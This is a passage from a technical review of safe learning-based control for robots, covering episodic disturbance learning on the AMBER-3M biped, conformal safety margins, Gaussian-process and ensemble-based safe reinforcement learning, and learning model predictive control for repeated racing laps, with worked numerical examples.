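If the error in the rate of h_e is at most δ, then h_e ≥ −δ/k. That means dh/dt ≥ −c·h − δ/k, and the same argument as before gives h ≥ −δ/(k·c). For example, if k and c are both 10 per second, an error of 2 metres per second squared can put the foot 2 centimetres past the edge. This argument covers only the smooth motion between footfalls. When a foot hits the ground, the robot's velocities jump and the limits change to those of the next stone, so h and h_e must also be non-negative at the start of every step for the bound to hold.

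### One error term for one controller

Separating a from b, as DaCBarF does, would require AMBER-3M's four motors to apply at least five suitably different combinations of torques while the robot is in roughly the same state. The robot can't do this while walking, because it stays up only while its motors follow a well-defined pattern, and large random departures would make it fall and might damage it. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues warn that networks trained on less varied recordings often lead to poor control, even if they fit the data closely.

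They therefore learn the total error without dividing it up. A fixed controller always applies the same input u(x) in the same state, so the error

e(x) = b(x) + a(x)·u(x)

depends only on the state, and ordinary walking data are enough to estimate it. The disadvantage is that e(x) is correct only for the controller that produced the data. A filter that uses the estimate will apply different torques, and because the error contains a(x)·u(x), it changes even in states that the robot has already visited.

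The researchers' algorithm, projected disturbance learning, adapts DaCBarF's loop by fitting a single network ê(x) to the difference between the measured rate of change and the original model's prediction. The new filter then adds ê(x) to that prediction.

As printed, the algorithm fits this network only to the newest recording. The method is therefore episodic but does not aggregate data, whereas Taylor and colleagues keep all recordings. The method also has no trust weights.

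To illustrate this choice, suppose that in a certain state the filter has to achieve dh/dt = 1, and the model is dh/dt = u. The real motor has only half the assumed effect, so dh/dt = 0.5·u. The first filter applies u = 1 and achieves 0.5, an error of −0.5. The next filter compensates by applying u = 1.5 but achieves only 0.75, because the larger input also produces a larger error. The table continues the calculation and repeats it for a motor with 2.5 times the assumed effect. "All data" means the filter uses the average of the errors recorded so far.

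| Rate achieved (1 required) | Half the effect, newest data | Half the effect, all data | 2.5 times the effect, newest data | 2.5 times the effect, all data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before learning | 0.50 | 0.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |
| After 1 episode | 0.75 | 0.75 | −1.25 | −1.25 |
| After 2 episodes | 0.88 | 0.81 | 4.38 | 1.56 |
| After 3 episodes | 0.94 | 0.84 | −4.06 | 1.09 |

With the weak motor, using only the newest data closes half of the remaining gap in every episode. Averaging is slower because it includes errors measured at inputs the filter no longer applies. With the strong motor, the filter is safe before it learns anything, but the first correction makes it unsafe. Using only the newest data then makes the input swing further in each episode, while averaging dampens the swings and brings the input closer to the correct value. In this example, the input settles with only the newest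 data if the motor has less than twice the assumed effect, and not otherwise.

Repeating the episodes can also show how the error changes with the input, which more data from the first controller cannot. In this state, a thousand recordings of that controller would lead to the same correction as one, because it applies the same input each time.

### Results in simulation and on the robot

Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues tested the algorithm in simulation and on the robot, using the same original model for both. In the simulator, they made the inertia of every limb ten times what the model assumed, without changing its mass. The real robot differed from the model because its joints had considerable friction and the measured masses and inertias were inexact.

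| | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|
| Stone width in the controller | 4 cm | 8 cm |
| Largest violation before learning | 2.0 cm | 9.2 cm |
| Episodes | 3 | 2 |
| Largest violation after learning | 0.3 cm | 1.9 cm |

The researchers first looked for a layout that the robot could cross, since some sequences of step lengths make it fall even if every foot lands where it should. Before learning, the simulated robot missed a stone and fell. Learning reduced the largest constraint violation by 85 per cent in simulation and 79 per cent on the physical robot. That is a large improvement from very little data, but the learned filter did not fully satisfy its constraints in either case.

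For the real robot, the researchers allowed for the remaining error by using stones 10 centimetres wide, 2 centimetres wider than those in the controller. This added only 1 centimetre at each edge, less than the remaining violation of 1.9 centimetres. The robot still crossed the stones, so the largest violation probably did not occur at landing.

The training runs did not stay within the safety limits. With the first filter, the real robot exceeded them by more than the width of a stone. A robot can collect such data by aiming for virtual stones on a flat floor, where a miss is harmless. The paper does not say whether the training runs took place on a flat floor.

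It also gives no figures for the episodes in between and no comparison with a single batch of equal size, so the benefit of the second and third episodes is unknown. The weak-motor example suggests they should help, particularly in simulation, where a tenfold inertia makes the motors less effective than the model predicts.

### A fixed margin for the worst case

Engineers can also leave the error unlearned and build in a margin. The filter then requires

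predicted dh/dt − δ ≥ −α(h),

where δ is at least as large as the error in any state. If the machine can always meet this condition, it stays in the original safe set. Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues tried such a filter in simulation, and it did keep the feet within the limits. But the robot walked badly, with hard footfalls and a torso that bent too far.

The margin has this effect because it is sized for the worst error in every state, even where the error is small or pushes the foot towards the middle of the stone. In the one-dimensional example, a margin of 0.5 would stop the state exactly at the limit of 1. Engineers who knew only that the drift was below 2 would have to use a margin of 2, and the state would stop at 0.54, losing almost half of the permitted range. A learned error term can be large in one state and small in another, so it avoids most of this loss. But it can be wrong,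 and Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues did not add a margin to cover its remaining error.

### Later work on walking robots

AMBER-3M learned to walk in another episodic experiment a year later. In *Neural Gaits*, Jimenez Rodriguez, Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues (2022) trained a network to choose the joint positions instead of filtering a planned gait. The network was trained to satisfy several barrier conditions, including limits on the torso angle and the height of the moving foot. Its only inputs were the two numbers that describe how the body tips over the standing foot. The learned correction applied to the predicted motion of these two numbers instead of to dh/dt.

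With the first network, the robot walked stably in simulation, but the real robot stumbled forward and could not walk without falling. The researchers recorded several trials, fitted the correction and retrained the network. The robot then walked unaided, but it handled different speeds reliably only after another round. These results support repeating the process on real hardware, but they only describe how the robot walked and include no violation counts or comparison at equal amounts of data. The paper's theorem about the full robot does not cover foot impacts.

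Paredes and Hereid (2026), in *Model-Informed Safe Reinforcement Learning for Bipedal Locomotion via Step-to-Step Prediction*, avoid part of the impact problem by predicting from one footfall to the next. They treat Digit, a humanoid robot, as an inverted pendulum of constant height. If B is the barrier function, their filter moves the planned foothold as little as possible so that

next B ≥ (1 − γ)·B,

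with γ between 0 and 1. The condition guarantees safety for the pendulum, but Digit does not move exactly like one. If the real B fell short of the prediction by at most δ at each step, the same reasoning as above would give B ≥ −δ/γ. Paredes and Hereid do not bound this difference. They checked the whole robot in simulation, where their method reduced the number of violations in a trial with external disturbances but allowed larger swings in sideways speed.

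### Does the loop settle?

Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues left the convergence of their algorithm to future work. The closest later result is in *Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (2026). There, Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues update a safety margin instead of a learned error term, but they face the same circular problem. The margin affects the controller, the controller affects which states and inputs occur, and these determine how large the margin must be. The same four researchers had dealt with a related problem in *Safe Planning in Interactive Environments via Iterative Policy Updates* (2025), where a robot's plan changes how others around it behave.

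In each episode, they run the current filter, which has margin r, from many random starting states and record the largest model error in each run. They then find a value q that the error stays below in a chosen share of runs, such as 90 per cent, with a small allowance for chance. Since q describes the current controller and not the next one, they add a reserve. The new margin is the smallest r_new for which

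r_new ≥ q + κ·|r_new − r|.

The number κ limits how much the largest error in a run can change when the margin changes by one unit. If r = 3, q = 2 and κ = 0.3, the new margin is about 2.23 instead of 2. As in projected disturbance learning, the method uses only the newest runs, because the errors in older runs came from other controllers.

If κ is valid and the filter can always satisfy its condition, the next controller is safe from at least 90 per cent of starting states, with a confidence that the designer chooses in advance. This guarantee applies separately to each episode after the initial one, including the runs that collect data. The paper also proves that the margin settles close to a final value if κ is below 1/3. More runs per episode reduce the sampling error, so the margin settles closer to that value. Without the reserve, the margin would settle for any κ below 1, but the controllers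 along the way would lose their guarantee. In the motor example, the equivalent of κ is 0.5 for the weak motor and 1.5 for the strong one, so only the weak motor's loop settled on the newest data.

Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues also constructed a case where a margin computed from old data makes the system unsafe. The model is dx/dt = u, the real system is dx/dt = −(1 + x)·u, and x must stay at or above zero. The original controller applies a constant negative input, so x rises and the system stays safe. When x is near zero, a filter with a margin from these runs requires a positive input, which raises x in the model. In the real system, that input lowers x, and the system leaves the safe set from practically every starting state. The example is extreme because the model gets the direction of the input's effect wrong, but the data used to compute the margin came entirely from safe runs.

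One simulated test of the method used a point robot that had to find its way between 17 round obstacles. Each episode collected 200 runs, and κ was 0.3. The margin fell from 2.75 to 2.38 within about two episodes. The error then stayed within the margin in 99.8 per cent of test runs, against a target of 90 per cent. A margin from the first episode alone achieved 66.8 per cent, and refitting without the reserve achieved 87.2 per cent. But the robot avoided every obstacle with all three methods, so the better margin made no difference to safety in this test.

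Applying the method to a real biped would be difficult. The value of κ given by the theoretical formula grows exponentially with the length of a run, so engineers would probably have to estimate κ from data. A 90 per cent guarantee with 95 per cent confidence also requires at least 150 runs in every episode, and Csomay-Shanklin and colleagues ran only two episodes on AMBER-3M.

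## Reinforcement learning that explores only where its models agree it is safe

The safety margin that made AMBER-3M walk badly was the same in every state. Some models supply an uncertainty with each prediction, so a controller can widen its margin where data are scarce and narrow it where they are plentiful. Several groups have used such models in reinforcement learning, where a computer improves a controller by trying it out and scoring the results with a numerical reward. Ordinary reinforcement learning tries risky inputs, so the safe versions restrict each trial to behaviour that, given the data so far, is very unlikely to cause harm.

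### A cautious test of one input

Suppose a safety filter requires dh/dt to be at least −0.4 in the current state. For one input, the model predicts −0.1 with a standard deviation of 0.2. A cautious filter subtracts two standard deviations from the prediction, gets −0.5 and rejects the input. If the standard deviation were 0.1, the bound would be −0.3 and the filter would allow the input.

The machine can't apply the refused input to collect the data that would reduce the uncertainty, so it has to learn from inputs that already pass the test. A Gaussian process makes this possible. It is a probability distribution over functions, and engineers specify it by choosing a kernel, a formula for how strongly the function's values at two points vary together. Here each point is a combination of state and input. Because the values at similar points vary together, a measurement at one reduces the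 uncertainty at the other. If the two values have correlation ρ, one noise-free measurement multiplies the standard deviation at the other point by √(1 − ρ²).

Suppose the machine applies a gentler input that the filter allows, and the effect of this input has a correlation of 0.87 with that of the refused input. The standard deviation for the refused input falls from 0.2 to 0.1. If the prediction for the refused input is still −0.1, the filter now allows it. A much gentler input with a correlation of 0.5 would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.17, and the bound of −0.45 would still be too low. The set of permitted inputs therefore tends to grow in small steps.

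*Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees* (Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues, 2017) uses this idea to enlarge a region from which a controller reliably returns a machine to its goal. The method starts with a controller that works near the goal and a Lyapunov function V. It divides the state space into small cells and checks whether V decreases in each cell, even under the worst dynamics within the Gaussian process's confidence interval. As the machine takes measurements inside the region that passes this check, the confidence intervals shrink and the region grows. In simulation, the method improved an inverted pendulum's controller without the pendulum ever falling. But the number of cells grows exponentially with the number of state variables.

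A year later, Koller, Berkenkamp and colleagues (2018), in *Learning-based Model Predictive Control for Safe Exploration*, checked planned trajectories instead of a whole region. Every plan must end in a known safe set, where a backup controller can keep the machine indefinitely. If the computer later fails to find a new plan, the machine can complete the previous one. Engineers must supply the backup controller and its safe set, although a racing car can build such a set from its past laps.

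### Checking a controller in many models at once

The cautious test above applies to one input at one instant. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) applies the same caution to whole rollouts of T steps, where every step brings a reward and a cost. The aim is to find the controller that maximizes expected total reward while keeping expected total cost at or below d. The controllers that collect the data must also satisfy this limit.

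After each episode, a Gaussian process gives a mean prediction and a standard deviation for the next value of every state variable. A dynamics model counts as plausible if its predictions lie within β standard deviations of the mean for every state and input. β has to be larger than 2 because the guarantee covers all states, inputs and episodes at once. With reasonable values in the paper's formula, β is about 6.5. The standard deviation in the example would then have to fall below 0.046 before the filter allowed the input.

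The algorithm checks each controller in a finite sample of the plausible models. Ideally, it would check the worst plausible model, but there are infinitely many to consider, and finding the worst one is generally intractable.

1. Before the first episode, draw M random functions from the Gaussian process. Each one is a complete candidate for the true dynamics.
2. Clip every candidate to the current confidence intervals. Where it predicts a value outside an interval, replace that value with the nearest end of the interval.
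3. Find the controller with the highest reward on the mean model, subject to two conditions. Its expected cost must be at most d − Δ in each of the M candidates, where Δ is a safety margin. The standard deviations along its predicted rollout must also add up to at least a set threshold.
4. Run this controller for one episode, add the record to the dataset and refit the Gaussian process.
5. Return to step 2. When no controller meets both conditions, drop the uncertainty threshold and keep the controller with the highest reward.

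New data enlarge the set of permitted controllers through clipping. In the earlier example, a candidate's value for dh/dt might be −0.45, below the required −0.4. Once the standard deviation has fallen to 0.1, the interval within two standard deviations of the mean runs from −0.3 to 0.1, so clipping raises the candidate's value to −0.3. A controller that failed only because of this candidate can now pass. The controllers the engineers knew to be safe at the start remain available because the candidates never leave their initial range.

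The uncertainty threshold makes the machine explore. Earlier algorithms instead added an uncertainty bonus to the reward, and engineers had to tune its weight. With a threshold, the controller can optimize only the reward whenever its rollout is already informative enough. Exploration can stop when no permitted controller reaches the threshold, because little is then left to learn within the permitted set.

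### The safety theorem

The theorem on safety during learning assumes that rewards and costs are bounded, and makes three further assumptions.

- The noise in each state variable is Gaussian with a known standard deviation σ, and independent from step to step.
- The engineers have a prior model and a bounded kernel. The difference between the prior model and the true dynamics is a function that the kernel can represent, and its norm, a measure of its size and roughness, is at most a known number B.
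- At least one controller stays below the cost limit by some fixed amount in every model that is plausible before learning.

Under these assumptions, with probability at least 1 − 2p, the final controller and every controller the algorithm runs each have an expected cost of at most d on the real machine. The engineers choose p, which must be below one half.

The proof needs only one good candidate. If M is large enough, then with probability 1 − p at least one candidate is within a chosen distance ζ of the true dynamics everywhere. The confidence intervals contain the truth with probability 1 − p as well, in which case clipping can only bring that candidate closer. Nobody knows which candidate it is, but this does not matter because the controller has to satisfy the limit in all of them. The real cost can exceed the cost in the good candidate by at most

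Δ = ζ · √n · T² · C_max / σ,

where n is the number of state variables and C_max the highest possible cost of one step. Since the algorithm demands a cost of at most d − Δ in every candidate, the real cost is at most d.

The margin Δ can be large. With four state variables, 100 steps, a maximum cost of 1 per step and a candidate accurate to a thousandth of σ, Δ is 20, and the maximum total cost is 100. If the limit d were below 20, no controller could pass.

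A smaller ζ reduces the margin but requires more candidates. The theorem asks for

M ≥ ln(p) / ln(1 − q), with q = exp(−n · (B²/2 + φ)),

where q is a lower bound on the chance that a random candidate is close enough, and φ grows as ζ shrinks. For B = 2, φ = 3 and p = 0.05, this comes to about 66,000 candidates for two state variables and 1.5 billion for four. Vignola and colleagues used 30. For 30 candidates to contain a good one with 95 per cent probability, each would need a chance of almost 10 per cent of being good. They describe the required number as a worst-case bound and found far fewer candidates sufficient in practice.

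### How many episodes the theory requires

A second theorem gives an upper bound on the number of episodes and compares the final controller with the best one. It needs two more assumptions. The first is that the prior model and the kernel are Lipschitz continuous, meaning there is a limit on how fast they change from point to point. The second concerns the information gain γ, which is the most that a given number of measurements can reduce the uncertainty. As the number of measurements grows, γ³ divided by that number must approach zero. Common kernels satisfy this second condition if they are smooth enough.

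With the same probability as before, the algorithm then stops after at most N episodes, where N is the smallest whole number with

N ≥ C · γ³ / ε².

Here γ is the information gain from all N · T measurements, and C is a constant that depends on the problem. The final controller's expected reward is within ε of the best in a comparison set.

The ε comes from the threshold in step 3. The error in a controller's predicted total reward is at most a known factor times the total uncertainty along its rollout, and the threshold is ε/2 divided by that factor. When the algorithm stops, every permitted controller's total uncertainty is below the threshold, so each predicted reward is correct to within ε/2. The algorithm might overrate the controller it picks by up to ε/2 and underrate the best one by up to ε/2, so its pick is at most ε worse than the best.

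Halving ε takes at least four times as many episodes. According to the proof, the bound on the number of episodes also rises with roughly the sixth power of the episode length T, so doubling T multiplies the bound by about 64. The theorem therefore proves that the loop ends, but it doesn't give a practical estimate of how much data a robot needs.

The comparison set leaves out some safe controllers. Its members must stay below the cost limit by more than ε + Δ, and a continuous path of such controllers must connect each of them to one that was safe at the start. Suppose a car initially knows how to pass an obstacle on the left. Passing on the right might be faster, but gradually changing one controller into the other produces controllers that drive into the obstacle. The theorem therefore does not guarantee that the algorithm will find the route on the right.

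Both theorems also assume that the search in step 3 finds the exact solution. In the experiments, it only approximated that solution, for example by subtracting a penalty from the reward for each violated condition.

### Results in simulation and on a model car

Gaussian processes become slow with large datasets because doubling the number of measurements multiplies the computation by eight. For larger systems, Vignola and colleagues replaced the Gaussian process with an ensemble, a set of neural networks trained separately to predict the same dynamics. Each network serves as one candidate and their disagreement serves as the uncertainty, but neither theorem covers this version.

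| | Pendulum and cart-pole | Five simulated robot tasks | Real model car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Gaussian process | neural networks | neural networks |
| Candidates | 30 | 5 | 5 |
| Data before learning | none for the pendulum, a dataset for the cart-pole | a dataset from a possibly unsafe controller | 25,000 transitions from a safe controller |
| Repetitions | 5 | 25 per task | 3 |
| Cost limit exceeded while learning | no | no | no |

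In the first two tasks, the controller had to swing up a pendulum, which was turned directly by a motor in the first task and mounted on a moving cart in the second. The cost was the pendulum's angular speed in the first task and the cart's distance from the centre of its track in the second. A version of the algorithm that checked the cost only in the mean model exceeded the cost limit in both tasks. This is unsurprising, because the controller with the highest reward often operates at the limit, where even a slight underestimate of the cost leads to a violation.

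In the main runs, the computer drew a new random prediction at every step of a rollout instead of following one candidate function throughout, a shortcut that the theorems do not cover. In a separate test, Vignola and colleagues used fixed candidates from the original Gaussian process, as the theory requires, and again saw no violations. When they drew new candidates after each episode, the cart-pole's cost slightly exceeded its limit of 1.5. The worst violation averaged 0.025 over the five repetitions.

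They also compared their exploration method with ActSafe, an earlier algorithm that ignores the reward for the first few episodes and only gathers information. On the pendulum, using the uncertainty threshold produced a good controller sooner than ActSafe did with three or five such episodes. However, they tuned the threshold by experiment and kept it constant, whereas the theorem specifies one that shrinks. If the threshold was too high, no safe controller could reach it, so the algorithm stopped exploring almost at once.

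The real car made 60 control decisions per second and had to reach a target behind an obstacle made of tyres. Its 25,000 initial transitions equal about seven minutes of driving. Over the next 75 episodes, the car earned more reward than the initial controller and kept its average cost within the limit. The mean-only version had higher costs.

The cost was the kinetic energy lost in collisions, and the limit of 15 allowed light contact with the tyres. As with the helicopter, the limit applies only to the expected cost, so nine runs without contact and one crash with a cost of 150 would comply. That may be acceptable for a model car and a stack of tyres, but it would be a poor safety rule for a car among pedestrians. Vignola and colleagues leave constraints that hold in every state to future work.

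They also did not compare the loop with a single batch of equal size, but the comparison with the mean-only version shows the benefit of checking several models, since both versions started from the same data.

### Learning fast enough to stop in time

Sometimes the uncertainty is so large that no input passes the test. In *Learning Safe Control via On-the-Fly Bandit Exploration*, Capone, Cosner and colleagues (2025) let the machine explore when this happens during a run, and refit the model immediately. Their method needs no backup controller, and its dynamics model can start at zero everywhere, with no prior knowledge of what the inputs do.

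The filter normally considers only inputs whose cautious bound on dh/dt is high enough, and applies the one closest to the desired input. If no input meets this condition, it applies the one with the highest optimistic bound. Suppose dh/dt must again be at least −0.4, and there are two possible inputs.

| | Predicted dh/dt | Standard deviation | Cautious bound | Optimistic bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
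| Input A | −0.6 | 0.05 | −0.7 | −0.5 |
| Input B | −0.7 | 0.3 | −1.3 | −0.1 |

Both inputs fail the cautious test. Input A is almost certainly inadequate because even its optimistic bound is too low. Input B has a worse prediction but could still be safe, so the filter tries it. If the result is good, the filter has found a safe input. Otherwise, the optimistic bound for B falls and the filter tries another input. Statisticians call this a bandit method, after the problem of choosing between slot machines with unknown payouts.

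The machine may be moving towards the boundary of the safe set during these trials, so they have to be very short. For example, suppose h is 0.1 and can fall by at most 10 per second, and the filter may need 1,000 measurements before some input passes. All the measurements together can then take only 0.01 seconds, which leaves 10 microseconds for each. (The paper's theorem prints the inequality for the sampling time the other way round, but its explanation calls for fast sampling, as the argument requires.)

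If sampling is fast enough, the theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the machine stays in the safe set and takes only finitely many exploratory measurements. Like the theorems of Vignola and colleagues, it assumes a suitable kernel and a known bound on the norm of the dynamics. It also assumes a limit on how fast the state can move, a starting point well inside the safe set, and a control barrier function that some available input can satisfy with a margin in every state. This last assumption is hard to verify on a machine whose response to its inputs is unknown.

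Capone and colleagues tested the method only in simulation. With a sampling time of 10 microseconds, or 100,000 samples per second, a car with adaptive cruise control kept its distance throughout a 100-second run and needed no more exploration after about six seconds. A quadrotor needed no more after about two seconds, but its thrust limit was very high, at 15,000, or about 1,500 times gravity if the unit is metres per second squared. In 100 simulations from different starting states, slower sampling led to failures, though fewer than when the filter explored with random inputs. The real model car made only 60 decisions per second.

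### Treating unfamiliar states as failures

In *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning*, Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues (2026) also do without a barrier function. Engineers only have to specify which states count as failures and provide some initial data. The method, Dyna-SAuR, then repeats three steps.

1. Fit an ensemble of seven neural networks to all data so far, and use their disagreement to mark where the model is reliable.
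2. Train a safety filter entirely inside the model. The filter learns which inputs to forbid in each state.
3. Train a controller in the model and on the machine with the filter switched on, and add the new recordings from the machine to the data.

During training, the filter earns 1 point for each step in which the simulated machine stays safe and within the reliable region. If the machine falls or leaves that region, the filter loses 100 points and the simulated run ends. The filter therefore keeps the machine away from unfamiliar states, even ones that might be harmless. As data accumulate, the reliable region expands and the filter restricts the controller less.

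Eisele and colleagues tested this on two simulated tasks, repeating each ten times. In the first, a cart had to carry an upright pole to a position near the end of its track without letting the pole tilt more than 24 degrees. The initial data came from balancing the pole far from that position, so the reliable region had to grow a long way before the cart could get there. Dyna-SAuR failed at most once per repetition during this process. The second task used a two-legged walker with 17 state variables and six inputs.

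In both tasks, Dyna-SAuR had at least 100 times fewer failures than the three other methods, including PPO-Lagrangian, which only limits the expected number of failures. Dyna-SAuR also achieved the highest reward of the safe methods with the cart and about the same reward as PPO-Lagrangian with the walker. A method with a learned model but no safety mechanism earned more in both tasks, which gives some idea of how much the safety mechanism reduces reward. The walker's performance stopped improving early, and Eisele and colleagues conclude that the reliable region is hard to expand when there are many state variables.

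The failure counts exclude failures during the initial data collection, which had no safety constraints. For the cart, this phase took 30,000 steps under a balancing controller with random disturbances. For the walker, it took 4 million steps, the same number as in 100 rounds of the later loop. The researchers gave the competing methods the same number of uncounted steps. The results are good evidence that the filter prevents failures once a decent model exists, but a real walking robot could fall many times while collecting the data for that model.

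Dyna-SAuR has no theorem that guarantees safety on the real machine. Instead, the researchers checked the cart's model on a grid of states from one training run. The error in the predicted next state was below 0.01 wherever the ensemble counted as reliable. The grid covered only two slices through the four-dimensional state space, and the researchers did not run this check for the walker.

### How much data a learned model saves

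With a dynamics model, a computer can test thousands of controllers for every rollout on the machine. In 2017, Nagabandi and colleagues used a neural network as the dynamics model for simulated robots and refitted it as new rollouts came in. In 2018, Chua and colleagues replaced the single network with an ensemble in *Deep Reinforcement Learning in a Handful of Trials using Probabilistic Dynamics Models*. Vignola and colleagues build on that ensemble, as do Eisele and colleagues. Schoellig and colleagues still say that methods with a dynamics model typically have the advantage of needing less data than methods without one.

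Recent work mostly compares one efficient method with another. *EfficientTDMPC* (Evers, Meo and colleagues, 2026) averages the predicted reward over several learned models and planning depths to make planning less vulnerable to model exploitation. On 42 simulated tasks, many of them with humanoid robots, it matched the final performance of its predecessor, BMPC, with 57 per cent fewer steps. It can also subtract a penalty for disagreement between the models when updating the controller, much as the cautious test subtracts standard deviations. The penalty helps in some tasks but not in others.

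*Precision at Speed* (2026) describes a method for a hydraulic excavator that needed 20 episodes to match an earlier model-based method that used more than 100. *The Surprising Difficulty of Search in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents a planner that clearly outperformed leading model-based methods on a collection of more than 50 simulated tasks. *Debiased Model-based Representations for Sample-efficient Continuous Control* (2026) reports large savings over two strong recent methods on many difficult tasks.

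The standard benchmarks in these comparisons measure reward but not safety. Their data budgets are also large for a real machine. For a typical budget of a million steps, the model car would have to drive for more than four and a half hours, with no limit on how often an unrestricted learner could hit the tyres.

### When the uncertainty is wrong

All of these methods depend on the estimated uncertainty being large enough wherever the model is wrong. A poorly chosen kernel can make it too small. Suppose the true dynamics vary twice as fast from point to point as the engineers assumed. With the widely used squared-exponential kernel, the correlation in the first example should then be 0.56, not 0.87. Measuring the gentler input would reduce the standard deviation only to 0.165, not 0.1. The correct bound is −0.43, so the filter should refuse the input, but it calculates −0.3 and allows it.

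A model class that is too simple causes an error that is harder to correct. In the one-dimensional example from the Segway section, the drift is x²/2, and a constant fitted to it between x = 0 and x = 0.5 equals its average there, 0.042. If each measurement has noise of 0.1, the standard deviation of this estimate is 0.01 after 100 measurements. Two standard deviations above the estimate is 0.062, while the true drift at the limit is 0.5. More data from the same region would only shrink the model's uncertainty around the wrong value. Schoellig and colleagues note this danger for Bayesian linear regression, which assumes that the model has the right form when it calculates the uncertainty of the coefficients.

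The predictions of a Gaussian process with a suitable kernel would remain uncertain at x = 1 because there are no measurements nearby. The predictions of neural networks in an ensemble usually disagree there too, but this isn't guaranteed, since five networks with the same structure and training data can make the same mistake. Vignola and colleagues found that five networks were enough in their tests. In the cart-pole task, a larger ensemble kept the cost further below the limit but slightly reduced the reward.

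New rollouts can reveal that the confidence intervals are too narrow if measurements fall outside them much more often than they should. But the machine may already have left the safe set by then. Projection-to-state safety can still limit how far it goes, but engineers need to know the largest error in dh/dt to calculate that limit, and they can't get it from an unreliable uncertainty estimate. The norm bound B is similarly hard to check from data, because a finite set of measurements cannot rule out a sharp change in the dynamics between two of them.

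### When there is no safe controller to start with

The algorithm of Vignola and colleagues can start only if some controller is safe in every initially plausible model. Vague prior knowledge makes this condition harder to meet, because the controller must then be safe in more models. The original filters in the Segway and AMBER-3M experiments would not have met it, because they broke the limits on the real machines.

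Engineers can sometimes find a slow or restricted controller that is safe, as with the model car's first 25,000 transitions. They can also narrow the set of plausible models with data from a simulator, if they can bound the difference between the simulator and the machine. A third option is to use old recordings, even from unsafe controllers. This adds no new risk to the machine, but whoever made those recordings had to take the risk then.

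## A racing car that reuses its completed laps

A car that can drive slowly round a track already has a safe controller to start from, and its recorded laps are useful for more than fitting a model. Each completed lap shows that the car can finish from every state it passed through. *Learning Model Predictive Control for Iterative Tasks* (Rosolia and Borrelli, 2016) uses this fact in a method called learning model predictive control (LMPC), which applies to tasks that a machine repeats from the same starting state. Every plan must end in a safe set, which LMPC builds from the machine's own successful runs, whereas the method of Koller and colleagues needs engineers to supply it.

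### The algorithm

As in the data centre's model-predictive control (MPC), the computer plans the inputs for the next N steps, applies only the first and then plans again. Short plans take less computation but can be dangerous. A racing car that plans one second ahead will accelerate along a straight until the next corner comes into the plan, and by then it may be too late to brake. LMPC keeps the plan short but requires it to end in a stored state. On the straight, the plan must therefore end at a position and speed from which the car has already got round the corner.

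Each time step has a cost h, which is zero at the goal and positive elsewhere. If every step before the finish line costs 1, the total cost is the lap time in steps. The sampled safe set contains every state visited in a successful run. For each stored state x, Q(x) is the recorded cost from x to the goal, or the lowest such cost if several runs passed through x.

1. Complete the task once by any safe means, such as driving slowly, and store all states with their values of Q.
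2. At each step of the next run, search for the N inputs that minimise the cost of the N planned steps plus Q at the last planned state. The plan must obey all limits on states and inputs, and its last state must be in the sampled safe set.
3. Apply the first input, measure the new state and plan again, until the machine reaches the goal.
4. Add the states of this run to the sampled safe set if the run succeeded, and start the next run.

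A failed run adds nothing to the safe set, whereas in DaCBarF a run that breaks the limit can be the most informative.

### A route through an unvisited state

Suppose a first run visits states 0 to 6 in order, taking six steps. The recorded costs Q are then 6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1 and 0. The machine can also go from state 1 to an unvisited state s in one step, and from s to state 4 in another. The second run uses two-step plans.

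| Current state | Permitted plan | Planned steps + Q | Next state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 → 1 → 2 | 2 + 4 = 6 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 → 2 → 3 | 2 + 3 = 5 | (not chosen) |
| 1 | 1 → s → 4 | 2 + 2 = 4 | s |
| s | s → 4 → 5 | 2 + 1 = 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 → 5 → 6 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 5 |

One more step takes the machine from 5 to 6, so the second run takes five steps. At state 0, the machine could not choose the plan 0 → 1 → s because it ended in s, which was not yet a stored state. From state 1, it could pass through s because the plan ended in state 4, which was stored. After the run, s enters the safe set with Q = 3.

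A one-step plan could never have found this route, and even two steps can be too few. If a shortcut led from state 1 to state 6 through two unvisited states, a run that used it would take four steps. A two-step plan from state 1 would end in the second unvisited state, where plans are not allowed to end, so every later run would still take five steps. A three-step plan would find the shortcut.

### Why a plan always exists and the cost never rises

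Rosolia and Borrelli prove that if the first run succeeds, a permitted plan exists at every step of every later run. At the start of a run, the first N steps of the previous run are such a plan, because both runs begin in the same state.

Suppose the current plan ends in a stored state x. The machine applies the first input and arrives exactly in the predicted state. The other N − 1 inputs still lead to x, and the recording contains the input that the machine applied there before. Adding this input gives a new N-step plan that ends in the next stored state. In the example, once the machine is in s, the rest of its plan is s → 4, and the recorded input adds the step 4 → 5. The computer can always use this plan if it doesn't find a better one.

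Every state the machine visits is therefore part of a plan that stays within the limits. The guarantee covers every run after the first, including those that collect data, whereas the helicopter theorem bounded only an average cost over controllers.

The same extended plan shows that the cost never rises. Let P be the total cost of the best plan, including Q at its end. After one step, the extended plan costs no more than P minus the cost of the step just taken. Adding this up over a whole run shows that the run costs no more than P at its start. Repeating the first N steps of the previous run was one of the available plans, so P at the start can't exceed the previous run's cost. Together,

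cost of new run ≤ P at the start ≤ cost of previous run.

In the example, these numbers are 5, 6 and 6.

The theorem does not guarantee that the cost reaches the lowest possible value. Rosolia and Borrelli prove a kind of optimality for strictly convex problems, provided that the runs settle into a fixed trajectory and have some room to vary around it. Otherwise the runs can settle on a route that is only locally optimal, as in the example with the longer shortcut.

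Both theorems require an exact model and no disturbances, because the machine must arrive exactly where it was planned to. Rosolia and Borrelli state that all guarantees are lost when there are disturbances.

### How much repetition adds when the model is exact

In one simulation, a car had to drive round an obstacle and stop at a target. The first run took 39 steps and the next four took 21, 18, 17 and 16. Without disturbances, repeating the first run would have recorded the same states again. A single batch from the first controller, however large, would therefore have led to a run of 21 steps. Driving with the new controllers saved the other five steps.

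In another simulation, with linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, nearly all the improvement came in the first learned run, which reduced the cost from 57.20 to 49.93. The next eight runs reduced it by only another 0.03 per cent.

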